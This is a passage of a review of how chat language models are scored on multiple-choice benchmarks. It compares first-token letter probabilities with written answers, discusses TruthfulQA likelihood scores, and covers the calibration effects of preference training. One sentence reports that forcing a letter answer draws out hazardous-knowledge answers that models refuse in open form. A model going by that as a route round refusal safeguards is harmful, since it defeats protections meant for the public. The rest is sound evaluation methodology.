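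For the first answer, they compared the probabilities of the option letters as the first token of the reply. They counted "Refused", an option on the survey questions, like any other. For the second, the model wrote a reply by taking the most probable token at each step, and a classifier identified the option chosen in the reply. Classifier errors would create false mismatches between the two answers, so they labelled 2,070 replies to the survey questions by hand and fine-tuned a small model on most of them. This model matched the human labels on 99% of the remaining replies, whereas a pattern search for an option letter matched 55%. For MMLU they reused a classifier from another study.

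They also varied the instruction. The loosest version asked the model to select one of the options. A second told it to give only a single letter, a third told it to start its answer with a single letter, and a fourth showed the format with a dummy question whose answer was "C".

On the survey questions, the reply chose a different option from the letter score in 66.2% of cases for Llama 2 7B and 13.3% for Llama 2 70B. On MMLU, where the models had to give only a single letter, the results were:

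| Chat model | Questions on which the two answers differ | Accuracy in writing | Accuracy by letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 9.0% | 66.3% | 65.9% |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 10.2% | 53.6% | 53.2% |
| Llama 2 70B | 13.2% | 55.6% | 53.9% |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 15.1% | 52.0% | 51.2% |
| Llama 2 13B | 35.3% | 47.6% | 40.2% |
| Llama 2 7B | 51.4% | 41.0% | 34.9% |

Two answers picked independently and at random from four options would differ 75% of the time, so the 7B model's letter score is a poor predictor of its written answers.

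Comparing only overall accuracy hides much of the disagreement between the two scoring methods. Mistral 7B v0.1's most probable option letter differed from its written answer on 15.1% of the questions, but the two accuracy figures are less than a percentage point apart. On the questions where the letter and written answer differed, only the letter was correct in some cases, only the written answer was correct in about as many, and both were wrong in the rest.

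All six models scored lower when scored by the probability of the option letter than by their written answers, and Wang and colleagues conclude that letter scoring underestimates chat models. Whether it does depends on the test and, within MMLU, on the subject.

### Why the two answers differ

A chat model often opens with something other than a letter, such as "Sure! Here's my response". Let $o$ stand for whatever the reply contains before it names an option, with $o=\varnothing$ if the letter comes first. The probability that the reply names option $k$ is

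$$P(\text{reply names }k)=\sum_{o}P(o\mid x)\,P(k\mid x,o)$$

Letter scoring compares the options only in the term where $o=\varnothing$. Suppose the first token is "A" with probability 0.02, "B" with 0.01 and "Sure" with 0.97, and that after "Sure" the model names B 80% of the time and A 20%. Letter scoring picks A, but the written reply names B with a probability of about 0.79. This model rarely starts a reply with a letter, so preference training had little opportunity to affect how the letters rank there.

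When the most probable first token is an option letter, the two answers must agree unless the reply later gives a different answer. Stricter instructions should therefore reduce the mismatch. On the survey questions, the mismatch fell for every model except Mistral 7B v0.2 as Wang and colleagues moved from the loosest instruction to the one that required a letter at the start.

The probability of a chat model's first token may also have little to do with whether the answer that follows is right. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) made Google's Gemma 4 31B begin its solutions to school maths problems with each of its 20 most probable first tokens in turn. The chat version gave the most probable token a probability of 0.995 and the twentieth about 0.0000003, but it solved almost the same share of problems whichever token it started with. In the base version, less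 probable first tokens led to fewer correct solutions. The problems were not multiple-choice, but the results show that a habit of phrasing can almost completely determine a chat model's first token.

The mismatch also arises because models copy the sample answer in the prompt, which has nothing to do with reward or belief. The dummy question with the answer "C" increased the mismatch in five of the six models, compared with the instruction to start with a letter. With the dummy question, C had the highest letter score in Llama 2 70B about 85% of the time, against 32% with the instruction, while the model's written answers were spread more evenly. When Wang and colleagues changed the sample answer to "A/B/C", both the letter scores and the written answers moved towards A and B, so the format affects written answers too.

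The third cause is refusal. Llama 2 7B refused 51.4% of the survey questions, either by choosing "Refused" or by declining in its own words (its mismatch on MMLU is coincidentally also 51.4%). The 70B model refused fewer than 10%. Refusals account for much of the mismatch on these questions, but a considerable part remains when they are excluded.

Some evaluators deliberately discard refusals. *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (2025) drops first tokens such as the "As" in "As an AI model I cannot" and keeps only the probabilities of "yes" and "no". This recovers the original ranking of the two answers if refusal reduced both probabilities by the same proportion, as in the previous section's arithmetic, but the score doesn't reflect the model's reluctance to answer.

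Refusal also reversed the usual result in one MMLU subject, moral scenarios, which asks whether characters in short stories did something clearly wrong. Llama 2 7B refused every one of these questions in writing, so its written score fell to zero, far below its letter score. That zero reflects the refusals and does not show whether the model knows the subject. The higher letter score does not prove knowledge either, because random guessing would also beat zero.

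### The gap depends on where the evaluator reads the probabilities

Lyu, Wu and Aji (2024), in *Beyond Probabilities*, tested five base models and a chat version of each on MMLU, Belebele (a reading-comprehension test) and TruthfulQA (817 questions that tend to draw out popular misconceptions). For letter scoring, they ended the prompt with "The correct answer is" so that a letter would be a natural next token. Three of their chat models are Llama 2 models that Wang and colleagues also tested on MMLU, which allows a rough comparison. In each cell, the first figure is for letters read as the first token of the reply, from *My Answer is C*, and the second is for letters read after "The correct answer is", from *Beyond Probabilities*.

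| Chat model | Questions on which the two answers differ | Accuracy in writing | Accuracy by letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 51.4% / 18.6% | 41.0% / 40.0% | 34.9% / 41.3% |
| Llama 2 13B | 35.3% / 23.8% | 47.6% / 47.0% | 40.2% / 48.5% |
| Llama 2 70B | 13.2% / 15.5% | 55.6% / 55.5% | 53.9% / 56.6% |

The two groups' written scores agree to within a point, but their letter scores differ by 3 to 8 points. In the second set-up, the letter scores are slightly higher than the written ones. The set-ups differ in other respects, so this is not a controlled comparison, but it suggests that much of the 7B model's 51.4% mismatch came from reading its probabilities at a point where it was about to write something else.

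The direction of the gap also changes with the test, so letter scoring does not always underestimate chat models. All five chat models that Lyu and colleagues tested scored lower by letter than in writing on TruthfulQA, and all five scored higher by letter on Belebele. The largest gap was on TruthfulQA, where Llama 2 70B scored 55.6% in writing and 35.8% by letter.

Mismatches between letter scores and written answers exist before chat training. Across five pairs of base and chat models and three tests, the chat model's letter score agreed with its written answers more often than the base model's did in 14 of 15 comparisons. On MMLU, for example, agreement rose from 59.1% to 76.2% for Llama 2 13B. The exception was Mistral 7B on MMLU, where it fell from 43.5% to 39.2%. A base model may not answer the question at all when it writes, so its written answers are a poor standard for comparison.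 The increase is therefore better evidence of learning to follow the format than of the model's beliefs.

Lyu and colleagues also listed the options and scored the full text of each one. On TruthfulQA, this agreed with Llama 2 13B Chat's written answers only 28.3% of the time, while letter scoring agreed 76.0% of the time. The chat model's preference training is unlikely to be the main cause of the low full-text agreement, because the base model's was almost the same, at 28.2%. This is so even though the chat model's results fit the pattern that style rewards should produce, with full sentences more distorted than letters.

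Lyu and colleagues found that adding one to five solved examples to the prompt lowered the agreement between option probabilities and written answers for all four models they tested on the English part of Belebele.

Tsvilodub, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Predictions from language models for multiple-choice tasks are not robust*, compared five ways of obtaining a model's answer. Their task tested understanding of indirect meaning rather than factual knowledge. It covered seven phenomena, including irony, deceit and metaphor, with 20 to 40 items for each and two to five options per item. In one method, the model wrote up to 50 tokens, which the researchers graded by hand. Two others scored either the text of each option or its label. In the fourth, the model rated each option on a five-point scale. The fifth measured how similar the model's internal representation of each option was to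 that of the prompt.

Label scoring worked best for three of the four models. OpenAI had trained the fourth, GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, with RLHF. Its written answers were more accurate than any other combination of model and method, and even scoring the option texts beat scoring the labels. For text-davinci-002, an earlier OpenAI model, the best method varied by phenomenon.

Tsvilodub and colleagues suggest that RLHF may have damaged the calibration of GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct's probabilities, though this would lower accuracy only if it also changed the ranking of the options. They also suggest that OpenAI had optimised the model to write coherent replies, so fewer of its written answers strayed off topic. This second explanation doesn't require any distortion of the probabilities. The study included only one such model, so its results cannot separate the two explanations.

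### Newer models

More recent open chat models show little or no gap between the two scores when they answer with only a letter. In *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias*, Sorokovikova, Eremenko and colleagues (2025) scored Llama 3.1 8B Instruct both ways on 1,800 MMLU questions, 100 from each of 18 subjects. They mainly wanted to know whether a persona in the prompt, such as "You are a migrant", would change the score, and they repeated the test with 12 personas. They instructed the model to reply with only a letter and read longer replies by hand.

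With the persona "human", the average score across subjects is 59.5% on written answers and 60.2% by likelihood. On moral scenarios, the subject Llama 2 7B refused entirely, the newer model scored 31% to 41% on written answers, depending on the persona, and 35% to 40% by likelihood.

Sorokovikova and colleagues preferred likelihood scoring because its results varied less across personas, with an average standard deviation of 0.013 against 0.020 for written answers. They did not report how often the two methods chose the same option on the same question. The methods can disagree even when their totals are nearly equal, as they did on 15% of the questions for Mistral 7B v0.1.

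Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scoring the Wrong Question*, did check individual questions. They gave three Qwen3 models, from the Chinese company Alibaba, 240 questions about reading passages, together with short notes in place of the passages. The most probable letter matched the written answer every time they could extract an answer from the reply. (The models ran without their optional reasoning mode.)

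The same models failed badly on a slightly different task. The prompt quoted a multiple-choice question, said that a reader would see only a short note about the passage, and asked how many out of 100 such readers would answer correctly. The permitted replies were 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. On 118 of 120 prompts, Qwen3-4B's most probable first token was an answer letter, because the model began by answering the quoted question. The five permitted numbers together had a median probability of about $10^{-15}$. Scoring only those numbers still produced a forecast, but it was no better than chance at distinguishing questions the reader got right from those it got wrong. The AUC averaged 0.49 over the three models, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When Guo and colleagues began the reply with "Out of 100 such readers, about", the AUC rose to 0.62.

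They recommend checking the total probability of the permitted answers, called $M$ earlier. A low total is a warning, but it does not prove that the ranking of the options is meaningless. In another experiment, the models judged whether their own answers to trivia questions were true. The tokens "True" and "False" together held a median probability of at most 0.00000005, yet the ratio of their probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones well, scoring 0.86 on the same scale.

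*Survey Response Generation* (2025) reports that researchers who simulate survey respondents still use first-token probabilities, and it tests two variations. One restricts the model's output to the option tokens. This cannot fix the mismatch that occurs when a model would start its answer with a word like "Sure", because it leaves the letters' ranking by probability unchanged. The other starts the answer with fixed text such as "My answer is" and reads the probabilities for the next token, which is then more likely to be a letter.

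For many closed models, evaluators cannot measure the gap between the two scores. *MORABLES* (2025), a test of moral reasoning based on fables, scored GPT-4o both ways because OpenAI released the probabilities of the 20 most likely tokens, which consistently included the option labels. Gemini Flash 2.0, Claude 3.5 and the reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek R1 offered no such access. Even with access, letter probabilities at the start of a reasoning model's reply would describe an answer given before its long reasoning, while its written answer comes after.

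### Questions with no valid option

Likelihood scoring always returns one of the listed options, even if all of them are wrong. In *Wait, that's not an option*, Góral, Wiśnios and colleagues (2024) tested whether written answers do better. They gave models questions with two wrong options, such as "1" and "4" for the sum 0 + 0, and told them to respond only with A or B. A model succeeded if it pointed out that neither option was right or gave the correct answer anyway. The questions included simple addition problems and items from MMLU and a medical exam. A control version had one correct option.

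On addition questions, GPT-4o always chose the correct option when there was one and always chose a wrong option when there was none. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did almost the same, avoiding the wrong options only 0.1% of the time when no option was correct, but this rose to 99% when the prompt warned that the right answer might be missing. When Góral and colleagues replaced the numbers with words like "chair" and "apple", GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku still picked an option.

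For a few models, results can be compared across stages of training. Qwen2-Math-7B succeeded on 99% of the additions as a base model and 16% after RLHF, and Qwen2.5-7B fell from 41% to zero. DeepSeekMath-7B went from 92% as a base model to 12% after instruction tuning, but reached 100% after RLHF, so preference training does not always make a model more willing to choose a wrong option. Results for Qwen2.5-14B were also mixed, with the base version doing better than the chat version on addition but not on MMLU.

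Góral and colleagues describe these choices as a failure of reflective judgement and report a similar tendency in people. Calling them obedience seems at least as reasonable, since the prompt permitted only two replies and success rates rose when the researchers dropped that instruction. Neither description implies that GPT-4o believes 0 + 0 is 1. An instruction can make a written answer differ from what the model represents as true, just as a reward for style can distort an option probability.

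The behaviour persists in newer models. *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* (2026) removed the right answer from a set of MMLU questions and told models they would lose points for wrong answers. GPT-5-mini still chose an invalid option on 46.5% of the questions and Qwen3-8B on 40.3%. The rates were still 42.2% and 32.7% on questions that the models otherwise answered correctly and consistently. Changing the size of the penalty made little difference for most models. Telling models explicitly that there might be no valid option reduced the rates, but no model's rate fell to zero.

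### Token probabilities as "revealed belief"

Wang and colleagues and Lyu and colleagues treat the written answer as the standard and the probabilities as a flawed substitute. In *Do Large Language Models Exhibit Cognitive Dissonance?*, Mondal, Dolamic and colleagues (2024) do the reverse. They call the next-token distribution a model's "revealed belief" and use "stated answer" for the option it chooses when asked. In their view, the chosen option shows only which answer ranked first, whereas the full distribution also shows how much probability the model gives to that answer and to the alternatives.

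Other papers give this view some support. *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies* (2025), which compares ways of measuring models' values, notes that sampled text can miss nuances in the underlying distribution. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026) examined 128 factual questions that the chat model Qwen3.5-9B answered wrongly in writing, even though it gave a probability of at least 0.2 to first tokens that begin the right answer. The written answers alone would suggest that the model did not have these facts. But likelihood scoring would also mark the model wrong on these questions if the wrong answer were among the options, because the wrong first token was the most probable one. An accuracy score ignores the size of the probabilities, which is where the extra information is.

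Option probabilities are most useful when a model refuses to answer in writing. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) found that on tests of hazardous knowledge, two models chose the correct letter about as often on questions they refused to answer in open form as on questions they answered.

Mondal and colleagues tested their idea on chance events, where the right distribution is known. One prompt described the roll of a fair die and ended with "The die lands on face". They compared the probabilities the model assigned to the possible next numbers with the true probabilities. To get the model's stated answer, they asked it a multiple-choice question about the probability of an outcome. They tested base and chat versions of open models in more than 500 such settings.

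Neither measure was reliably better. For a single fair die, the larger models' stated answers were almost always correct, while their revealed distributions favoured face 1. When the prompt specified that the roll was even and greater than two, Llama 3 70B's revealed distribution was within 0.10 of the true probability for every face, but its stated answer was always wrong. With two coins, the same model's revealed distribution was off by 0.20 for at least one outcome, while its stated answer was always right.

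Using these results to defend likelihood scores on factual tests has two problems. First, Wagner and Abend's objection about reporting bias applies to the revealed distribution. Llama 3 70B preferred "Left" to "Right" even when the prompt called them equally likely, which looks more like a habit of language than a belief about the odds. Second, Mondal and colleagues also obtained the stated answers from next-token probabilities over the multiple-choice options, so by their definitions, letter scoring on a factual test measures a stated answer. Their experiment compares two prompts and does not show whether a model's letter probabilities or its written reply is closer to its beliefs.

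Accuracy can sometimes help decide between the two answers. In the first comparison, Llama 2 7B scored 6 points higher on MMLU with written answers than by letter probability, even though it refused to answer a whole subject, so the letter score must have missed information that the model could use. But the model may also work out an answer while writing that it did not have when it began, and on questions that invite a misconception, the less accurate answer may be the one it believes. A belief, as defined earlier, has to carry over to other tasks, and none of these experiments tested whether the most probable option or the written choice does.

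## Comparisons before and after training on tests that score whole sentences

Testing a model before and after chat training can show what the training changed, which comparing two scores from the finished chat model cannot do. Rewards for style should affect tests that score whole sentences the most. TruthfulQA is the standard test of this kind for popular misconceptions.

### TruthfulQA and its two likelihood scores

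For *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote 817 questions that some people answer wrongly, such as what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot. The questions are meant to catch imitative falsehoods, which are false statements to which a model assigns high probability because people often write them. They tried draft questions on GPT-3 and dropped those it consistently got right, which left 437. They then wrote another 380 without this filter. Each question has several true and several false reference answers.

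In the main version of the test, the model writes an answer and a person judges it. The likelihood version uses sentence scoring without listing the options in the prompt. Evaluators use two scores, known as MC1 and MC2. For question $i$ of $N$, let $T_i$ be the true reference answers, $F_i$ the false ones, and $t_i^*$ the single true answer that MC1 uses:

$$\text{MC1}=\frac1N\sum_{i}\mathbf 1\!\left[P(t_i^*\mid x_i)>\max_{f\in F_i}P(f\mid x_i)\right]$$

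$$\text{MC2}=\frac1N\sum_i\frac{\sum_{t\in T_i}P(t\mid x_i)}{\sum_{t\in T_i}P(t\mid x_i)+\sum_{f\in F_i}P(f\mid x_i)}$$

MC1 is the share of questions on which the designated true answer is more probable than every false one. MC2 is the average share of probability that goes to true answers. Neither score corrects for answer length.

MC2 can also change when the ranking of the answers does not. In the earlier temperature example, sharpening turned probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 into 0.84, 0.15 and 0.01. If the first answer is true, MC2 rises from 0.60 to 0.84. If the second is true, MC2 falls from 0.30 to 0.15. MC1 stays the same in both cases, so a change in MC2 alone may reflect only a change in confidence.

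### How a taste for a certain tone changes both scores

*portallib tasks*, a collection of test questions on Hugging Face, contains a copy of the item "Which countries work more hours than Mexicans?" The true answer is "Mexicans have some of the highest hours but Cambodia might be higher." Two of the false answers are unqualified statements about half as long.

Suppose a reference model gives these three answers log-likelihoods of −12.0, −12.7 and −13.8 (the numbers are invented). Preference training then adds a reward of 0.1 for either plain assertion or caution. With $\beta=0.1$, this multiplies the odds of a rewarded answer against an unrewarded one by $e$, as in the earlier style example. The table shows each answer's share of their combined probability.

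| Answer | Before training | After a reward for plain assertion | After a reward for caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mexicans have some of the highest hours but Cambodia might be higher (true) | 60% | 36% | 80% |
| Americans work longer hours than Mexicans (false) | 30% | 48% | 15% |
| Canadians work harder than Mexicans (false) | 10% | 16% | 5% |
| **MC1 on this item** | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| **MC2 on this item** | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.80 |

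The model's information about working hours is the same in all three columns.

Length can matter much more than tone. The real item has another false answer, "The United States." This three-word answer might well have a log-likelihood of −5, which would make it about 1,100 times as probable as the true one. The model would then fail on MC1 and score almost zero on MC2, even if it knew the answer. But if slightly more than two thirds of raters prefer the long, careful true answer to the short false one, ideal training at $\beta=0.1$ puts the true answer ahead. The score would improve greatly without the model learning anything about Mexico or Cambodia.

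### True and false answers differ in style

True and false answers differ in style on average. If they didn't, these effects would largely cancel out over 817 questions. The evidence for the style difference comes from a newer version of the test, which *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* (Evans, Chua and Lin, 2025) introduced to fix another problem.

Many evaluators had begun to list all of TruthfulQA's multiple-choice options in the prompt and ask the model to pick one. In the old version of the test, several of the false answers are paraphrases of each other, so a model can do well by choosing the odd one out. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) reported that a simple decision tree could reach 79.6% accuracy on that version without seeing the questions. Likelihood scoring avoids this shortcut because the model never sees the other options. The new version pairs one true answer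 with one false answer. Evans and colleagues chose the false answer by hand to express the misconception in a format and length similar to the true answer's where possible.

They found that models' results on the two versions were very highly correlated, and concluded that past results are probably valid. They also noted that nearly all models did better on the binary version, even though a model that looked for the odd one out should have done better with more options. This second argument is weak because random guessing gets 50% with two options but only 17% to 20% with MC1's five or six, so scores should rise anyway.

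In the binary version, an answer's style still gives clues to whether it is true. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier on six features of an answer's text, including its length, its number of negations and how much it hedges. The classifier didn't have access to the question, but it distinguished true answers from false ones with 68.9% accuracy, where chance is 50%. True answers tend to be slightly longer and more hedged. According to the paper's project page, 25% of true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of false ones.

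A chat model that becomes more inclined to hedge or to begin with "No" should therefore score higher on TruthfulQA without learning any facts. Namjoo and colleagues acknowledge that the association between such wording and correct answers is partly legitimate, because "No" is often the right response to a question about a misconception.

Removing the pairs that contributed most to the clues left 476 of the 790 pairs and brought the classifier close to chance. The 14 open models ranked very similarly on the smaller set and the full one (a rank correlation of 0.915). Style differences therefore do not seem to determine most comparisons between models. They could still shift a single model's score during training, since the correlation depends only on the models' order.

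Namjoo and colleagues also released 131 questions in which the false answer has the style of a typical true one and the true answer is a bare assertion. An evaluator could use these to check why a chat model improved on TruthfulQA. Its score on these questions should also rise if it has become better at recognising misconceptions, but fall if it has only come to favour cautious answers.

### A fall in accuracy after chat training

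In *More RLHF, More Trust?*, Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024) gave chat training to three Pythia base models, with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, and to the base model Llama-7B. They first fine-tuned each model to imitate the preferred replies in about 100,000 comparisons from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. They then trained one copy of each with DPO and another with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm often used for RLHF.

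Accuracy on TruthfulQA fell by an average of 25% across the models and both algorithms, and supervised fine-tuning caused most of the fall. This percentage seems to be relative, so that an accuracy of 40%, for example, would fall to 30%. (The paper also reports a 31% improvement on an ethics test, where the error rate fell from 56.8% to about 39%.)

This result comes from written answers, not MC1 or MC2 scores. The researchers gave the model four or five options in the prompt, asked it to repeat the correct one, and graded what it wrote. The result therefore cannot show that chat training distorts likelihood scores, but it raises the same problem of interpretation. The models may have become less truthful, come to prefer certain phrasings, or become worse at following the format.

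The format explanation is hard to dismiss. Before training, the four models repeated one of the options in 92% to 100% of their replies, but the paper doesn't report this figure for the trained models. Fine-tuning on conversations could easily teach a model to comment on the options instead of repeating one. Even a reply that looks correctly formatted can be ambiguous. In the appendix's sample reply, the model writes the number of the true option followed by the text of a false one.

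A preference for certain phrasings could also explain the fall, since the model had to write out a full sentence. But supervised fine-tuning uses no rewards or rejected replies, so neither the reward tilt nor likelihood displacement can explain most of the fall. If such a preference was responsible, the models probably learned it by imitating the example replies.

A greater tendency to answer "Yes" could explain two other results in the study. After training, the models agreed with stereotyped statements more than 80% of the time, up from less than 40%, and they scored higher at recognising immoral actions. The bias score counted how often the models answered "Yes", and "Yes" was the right answer to every question in the ethics test. Answering "Yes" more often would therefore make bias look worse and ethics look better, even if what the models represented about either subject had not changed.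 Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju themselves suggest that the training made models more inclined to agree with users.

To test the format explanation, researchers could report how often the model repeats an option at each stage, and how accurate it is when it does. They could also use Lin and colleagues' matched control questions, which change one to three words of a TruthfulQA question to turn it into ordinary trivia. A model that has trouble with the format should do worse on these questions too, but one that has become more prone to misconceptions should do worse mainly on the originals. To test the phrasing explanation, researchers could write every true and false answer in both a blunt and a cautious style and see whether the fall depends on which answer gets which style.

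### Gains after chat training

Other comparisons point in the opposite direction. Lin and colleagues include outside groups' results for newer models, among them InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI fine-tuned on human preferences. Human judges found its written answers more truthful than those of the original GPT-3. On the likelihood version of the test, the largest models in the original study had done worse than smaller ones, but performance improved with size again among the largest InstructGPT models. The same happened with Gopher, whose pre-training data Lin and colleagues describe as more heavily filtered, so preference training is not the only possible cause.

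A model's written answers can score higher on truthfulness almost entirely because the model is more cautious, since the benchmark counts "No comment" as a true answer. When Lin and colleagues gave GPT-3 a prompt that encouraged truthful answers, with no further training, its share of true answers rose from 20% to 58%, but the share that were both true and informative rose only from 18% to 21%. Preference training that rewards caution could have a similar effect, so a higher truthfulness score does not by itself show that a model states more facts correctly.

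Evans and colleagues also report that base models score well below chat models that do about as well on general tests such as MMLU. They take this as evidence that training after the base stage makes models substantially more truthful. But they mention that developers may design this training to target TruthfulQA or questions inspired by it. Some of the gain could then come from practice on the same misconceptions. To rule this out, a developer would have to remove the benchmark's questions and close paraphrases from the training data and retrain the model.

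These comparisons are evidence that chat models often do better on TruthfulQA, but they do not separate knowledge from style. None of them scores a single model by MC2 at each stage of training through DPO. Together with the fall that Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju found, the comparisons suggest that the direction of the change depends on the training data and the form of the test.

### Chat models are worse at predicting text they did not write

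Sentence scoring measures the probability a chat model assigns to sentences it might never write. In *Predicting vs. Acting*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2024) tested how well models predict such text before and after RLHF. They compared base and chat versions of Llama 2 and OLMo on nine text collections, including Wikipedia, news stories and conversations with assistants. They measured perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, which is lower when a model predicts better.

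The chat models had consistently higher perplexity than their base models, even on conversations of the kind used in their training. When the researchers trained both kinds of model further on the text they were to predict, the chat models still did worse. The chat models may still contain the information needed for prediction, but it was not easy to recover.

Higher perplexity can change the ranking of options even if it affects all text equally. In the example about Mexico, the true answer has 12 words and a log-likelihood of −12.0, and the false answer, about Americans, has six words and a log-likelihood of −12.7. Suppose that chat training lowers the log-probability of every word by 0.15, which raises perplexity per word by about 16%. The true answer falls to −13.8 and the false one to −13.6, so the false answer now ranks first. This calculation doesn't depend on what raters prefer or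 what the model represents as true. Since TruthfulQA's true answers are slightly longer on average, a general loss of predictive ability would tend to lower a model's score. Dividing each answer's log-likelihood by its length would remove this effect.

Li, Shi and colleagues also checked whether chat models only assign worse probabilities or also rank words less well. They used LAMBADA, a test in which the model must predict the last word of a story passage, and counted how many wrong tokens the model ranked above the right one.

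| Llama 2 model | Right word predicted exactly | Average number of wrong guesses |
|---|---|---|
| 7B base | 68.4% | 7.6 |
| 7B chat | 56.7% | 10.0 |
| 70B base | 67.6% | 6.2 |
| 70B chat | 66.5% | 8.6 |

The ranking got worse, so adjusting a single temperature could not repair it. But the 70B chat model predicted the exact word almost as often as its base model. The task also involves ranking the whole vocabulary as continuations of a story, which is quite different from ranking a true sentence against a false one. The results make it plausible that chat models rank reference answers less reliably, but they don't measure how often that happens on factual tests.

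When the chat models continued their own text, they gave their most probable token an average probability of nearly 0.9, compared with less than 0.7 for the base models. But on text written by people, the chat models spread their probability over slightly more tokens than the base models did. The sharper probabilities in a chat model's own replies therefore may not appear when an evaluator scores reference answers written by someone else.

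Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju found the same narrowing in their own models. Llama-7B's perplexity on text it had generated fell from 6.38 as a base model to 6.10 after supervised fine-tuning and 5.72 after PPO. This supports the claim that chat training makes a model's own writing more predictable, but does not test how well the model predicts text written by people.

Li, Shi and colleagues argue that the trade-off may be unavoidable, because a model that writes long, coherent replies has to limit its uncertainty about what it will write next. The explanation is reasonable, but their experiments cover only a few model families and one general approach to training, so they do not show that every method of preference training must make prediction worse.

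### Inferring a new belief from six possible replies

Researchers also use sentence scoring to test whether training has given a model a new belief. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, trained ten open chat models on short reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus. Each version of a model was trained on about 343 replies written as if by someone who believes they are worthless, unlovable, incapable, worthy, lovable or capable.

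Each test item described a new situation and offered six possible replies, one for each belief. The reply with the highest average log-likelihood per token counted as the model's choice. On kinds of question that the training had not covered, such as how the speaker copes or what they remember, the models chose the trained belief 14 to 24 percentage points more often than before training, when they chose it 16.7% of the time on average, which is chance.

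A model could produce this result just by coming to favour a certain kind of reply. The shift did not appear in models that Wu and colleagues trained on emotionally neutral replies to the same events, so fine-tuning alone does not explain it. A general move towards gloomy or cheerful replies explained only part of the shift, because models chose the belief they were trained on more often than the other two beliefs of the same tone. In nine of the ten models, the shift also remained after adjusting for how similar each reply was in meaning to the training text.

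In the most direct control for a general preference, Wu and colleagues measured how probable each reply was after the neutral prompt "Say something." and subtracted this from its score in the situation, much like the PMI correction described earlier. This reduced the shift in Llama 3.1 8B from about 22 points to 6.1. Among replies with the same tone as the trained belief, the trained belief's share was 35.9%, close to the 33.3% expected by chance. Most of the measured shift therefore came from certain replies becoming more probable whatever the situation.

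The models may still have acquired a belief. Someone who believes they are incapable might express it in response to almost any prompt, and the subtraction would remove that too. But given this result, the choice among six replies cannot show whether the models hold such a belief or just have a habit of talking in a certain way.

Behaviour on an unrelated task is better evidence. Wu and colleagues added "I don't know" as an option to TruthfulQA questions and measured its share of the probability. They compared models trained on the "incapable" replies with models trained on the "capable" ones, using only questions that both had answered correctly without the extra option. The "incapable" models gave "I don't know" 2.7 to 5.6 times as much probability as the "capable" models did. The phrase occurred in only 4 of the 343 replies used to train the "incapable" models, so they were not simply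 copying it.

Without the extra option, the two kinds of model differed in accuracy by about two percentage points at most. Training on a few hundred emotional reactions therefore changed how much probability the models gave a non-answer but barely changed their accuracy on the facts. However, the task still scores answers by likelihood and has no neutral-prompt control, so a general preference for self-doubting replies could also explain this result.

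The choice of measurement also affects how specific the trained belief appears. Wu and colleagues gave two of the models standard questionnaires on self-esteem, loneliness and confidence in one's abilities, and measured the probability the models gave each numerical rating. If training had instilled a specific belief, scores on the matching questionnaire should have changed most. This happened for none of the three pairs of opposite beliefs in Llama 3.1 8B and for one of the three in Qwen3-8B. With another likelihood-based measure, added afterwards, it happened for two of the three in both models.

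## Comparisons of calibration before and after training

OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) plotted the model's confidence against its accuracy on a subset of MMLU, before and after reward-based training. The model's probabilities closely matched its accuracy before this training but not after it. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (Xiao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) credits the GPT-4 report with first observing this problem and reports the same problem in four open chat models.

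The plot depends on the probability that the model gives each answer, which can differ from the model's estimate of how likely that answer is to be right. Suppose this estimate is 80% and the model gives the answer with probability $q$. As in the earlier coin example, rewarding only correctness pushes $q$ towards 1, though a KL penalty would hold it somewhat below. To make $q$ settle at 0.8, developers would need a proper scoring rule, a reward that is highest on average when $q$ matches the model's estimate. The logarithmic score is one example, since its average, $0.8\log q+0.2\log(1-q)$, is highest at $q=0.8$. Pre-training uses this score, but applies it to the next token of a text rather than to the right answer.

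Reward-based training can therefore be expected to worsen calibration even if the model's estimates of what is true stay the same. An evaluator who treats the top-ranked option as the model's belief has more reason to care whether training also changed the order of the options.

### Testing for sharpening with a temperature

If training only sharpened the probabilities, as a lower temperature does, dividing every log-probability by the same constant should restore calibration. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) tried this at Anthropic in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. They mainly studied pre-trained models with up to 52 billion parameters. The largest were well calibrated on several multiple-choice tests, including TruthfulQA, when the prompt listed the options with letters. The researchers did not expect calibration without such a list, because probability would be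 split between answers like "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president".

Kadavath and colleagues also ran what they call a "quick experiment" on a chat model that Anthropic had made from the same base models with RLHF. Its letter probabilities looked badly miscalibrated, but a temperature of 2.5 largely fixed them on three different tests. Because the same temperature worked on all three, the correction is less likely to have just fitted the quirks of one test. They also mention an earlier finding that, on a test of gender bias, RLHF models scored much like a base model at a lower temperature. So RLHF probably changed these models mainly by sharpening their probabilities. They warn that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that adjusting the temperature can't repair.

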